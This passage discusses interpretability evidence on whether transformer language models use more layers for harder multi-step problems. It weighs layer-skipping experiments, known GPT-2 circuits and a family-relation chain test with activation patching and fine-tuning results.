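Several known circuits have essential steps in the second half of the model. In GPT-2 small, the MLPs that compute greater-than are in the last four of 12 layers, and the name movers for indirect object identification are in the last three. Llama-3-70B is a close relative of the main model Csordás and colleagues tested. It retrieves the name of the right drink only between layers 52 and 56 of 80, so this step does more than refine a prediction.

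These examples are compatible with the layer-skipping results. The late lookup in Llama-3-70B uses information that reached the last token by layer 34, so it depends on the first half of the model and not necessarily on other late layers. A circuit with several early steps and one or two late ones would fit the results of Csordás and colleagues, which are stronger evidence against a long chain in which each of many late layers depends on the output of the one before.

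Even so, the skipping test could miss such a chain. It compares whole output vectors, and a signal can determine the answer while making up only a small part of a layer's output. In GPT-2 small, changing the outputs of four of the 144 heads makes the model choose the wrong name. Other components can also compensate for a skipped layer, as the backup heads did when researchers removed the name movers. But skipping a layer also gives later layers inputs unlike those they received in training, which could make the layer seem more important than it is.

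The experiment on multi-hop and maths questions is weaker evidence for shallow circuits than it appears. The depth score measures only effects on later tokens, so it misses steps that happen entirely at the token where the model produces its answer. A harder maths problem may also have a longer written solution without needing more computation per token. And a model that can't chain four facts without writing out the steps wouldn't be expected to use all the layers a four-hop question requires. The average scores could therefore stay flat even if a model used more depth on the hard questions it can answer.

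*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that avoids some of these problems. Each story contains a chain of 2 to 10 family relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." The model must then use a single token to complete a sentence about how two of the people are related, so it has to work out the answer in one forward pass.

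Some of the larger models that Curth and colleagues tested, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, began to favour the right answer several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. They also changed one relation in a story and patched activations to see where the information about it travelled. This information began moving to other tokens at an earlier layer in longer stories, so models generally spent more layers combining information. The evidence for pretrained models is limited because many of them answered poorly and the patching tests included wrong answers.

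The difference was clearer after training on the task. When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, accuracy on longer chains rose in later layers, especially in the larger models. Csordás and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was strongest in MoEUT, which uses the same weights at every depth, and when training scored only the answers. The flat pattern in pretrained models may therefore come partly from training on general text, and is not a fixed property of transformers.

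More depth did not help the fine-tuned models with chains longer than those in training. The fully fine-tuned models handled chains of up to 10 relations but did worse on chains of 11 to 15. When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention weights, the models kept their accuracy on the longer chains. In these models, the answer became readable at about the same layer for every chain length, although patching showed that they too used more layers to combine information in longer stories. They may have combined several relations in parallel, but the longest stories also contain many sibling relations, which often leave the answer unchanged and make shortcuts possible.
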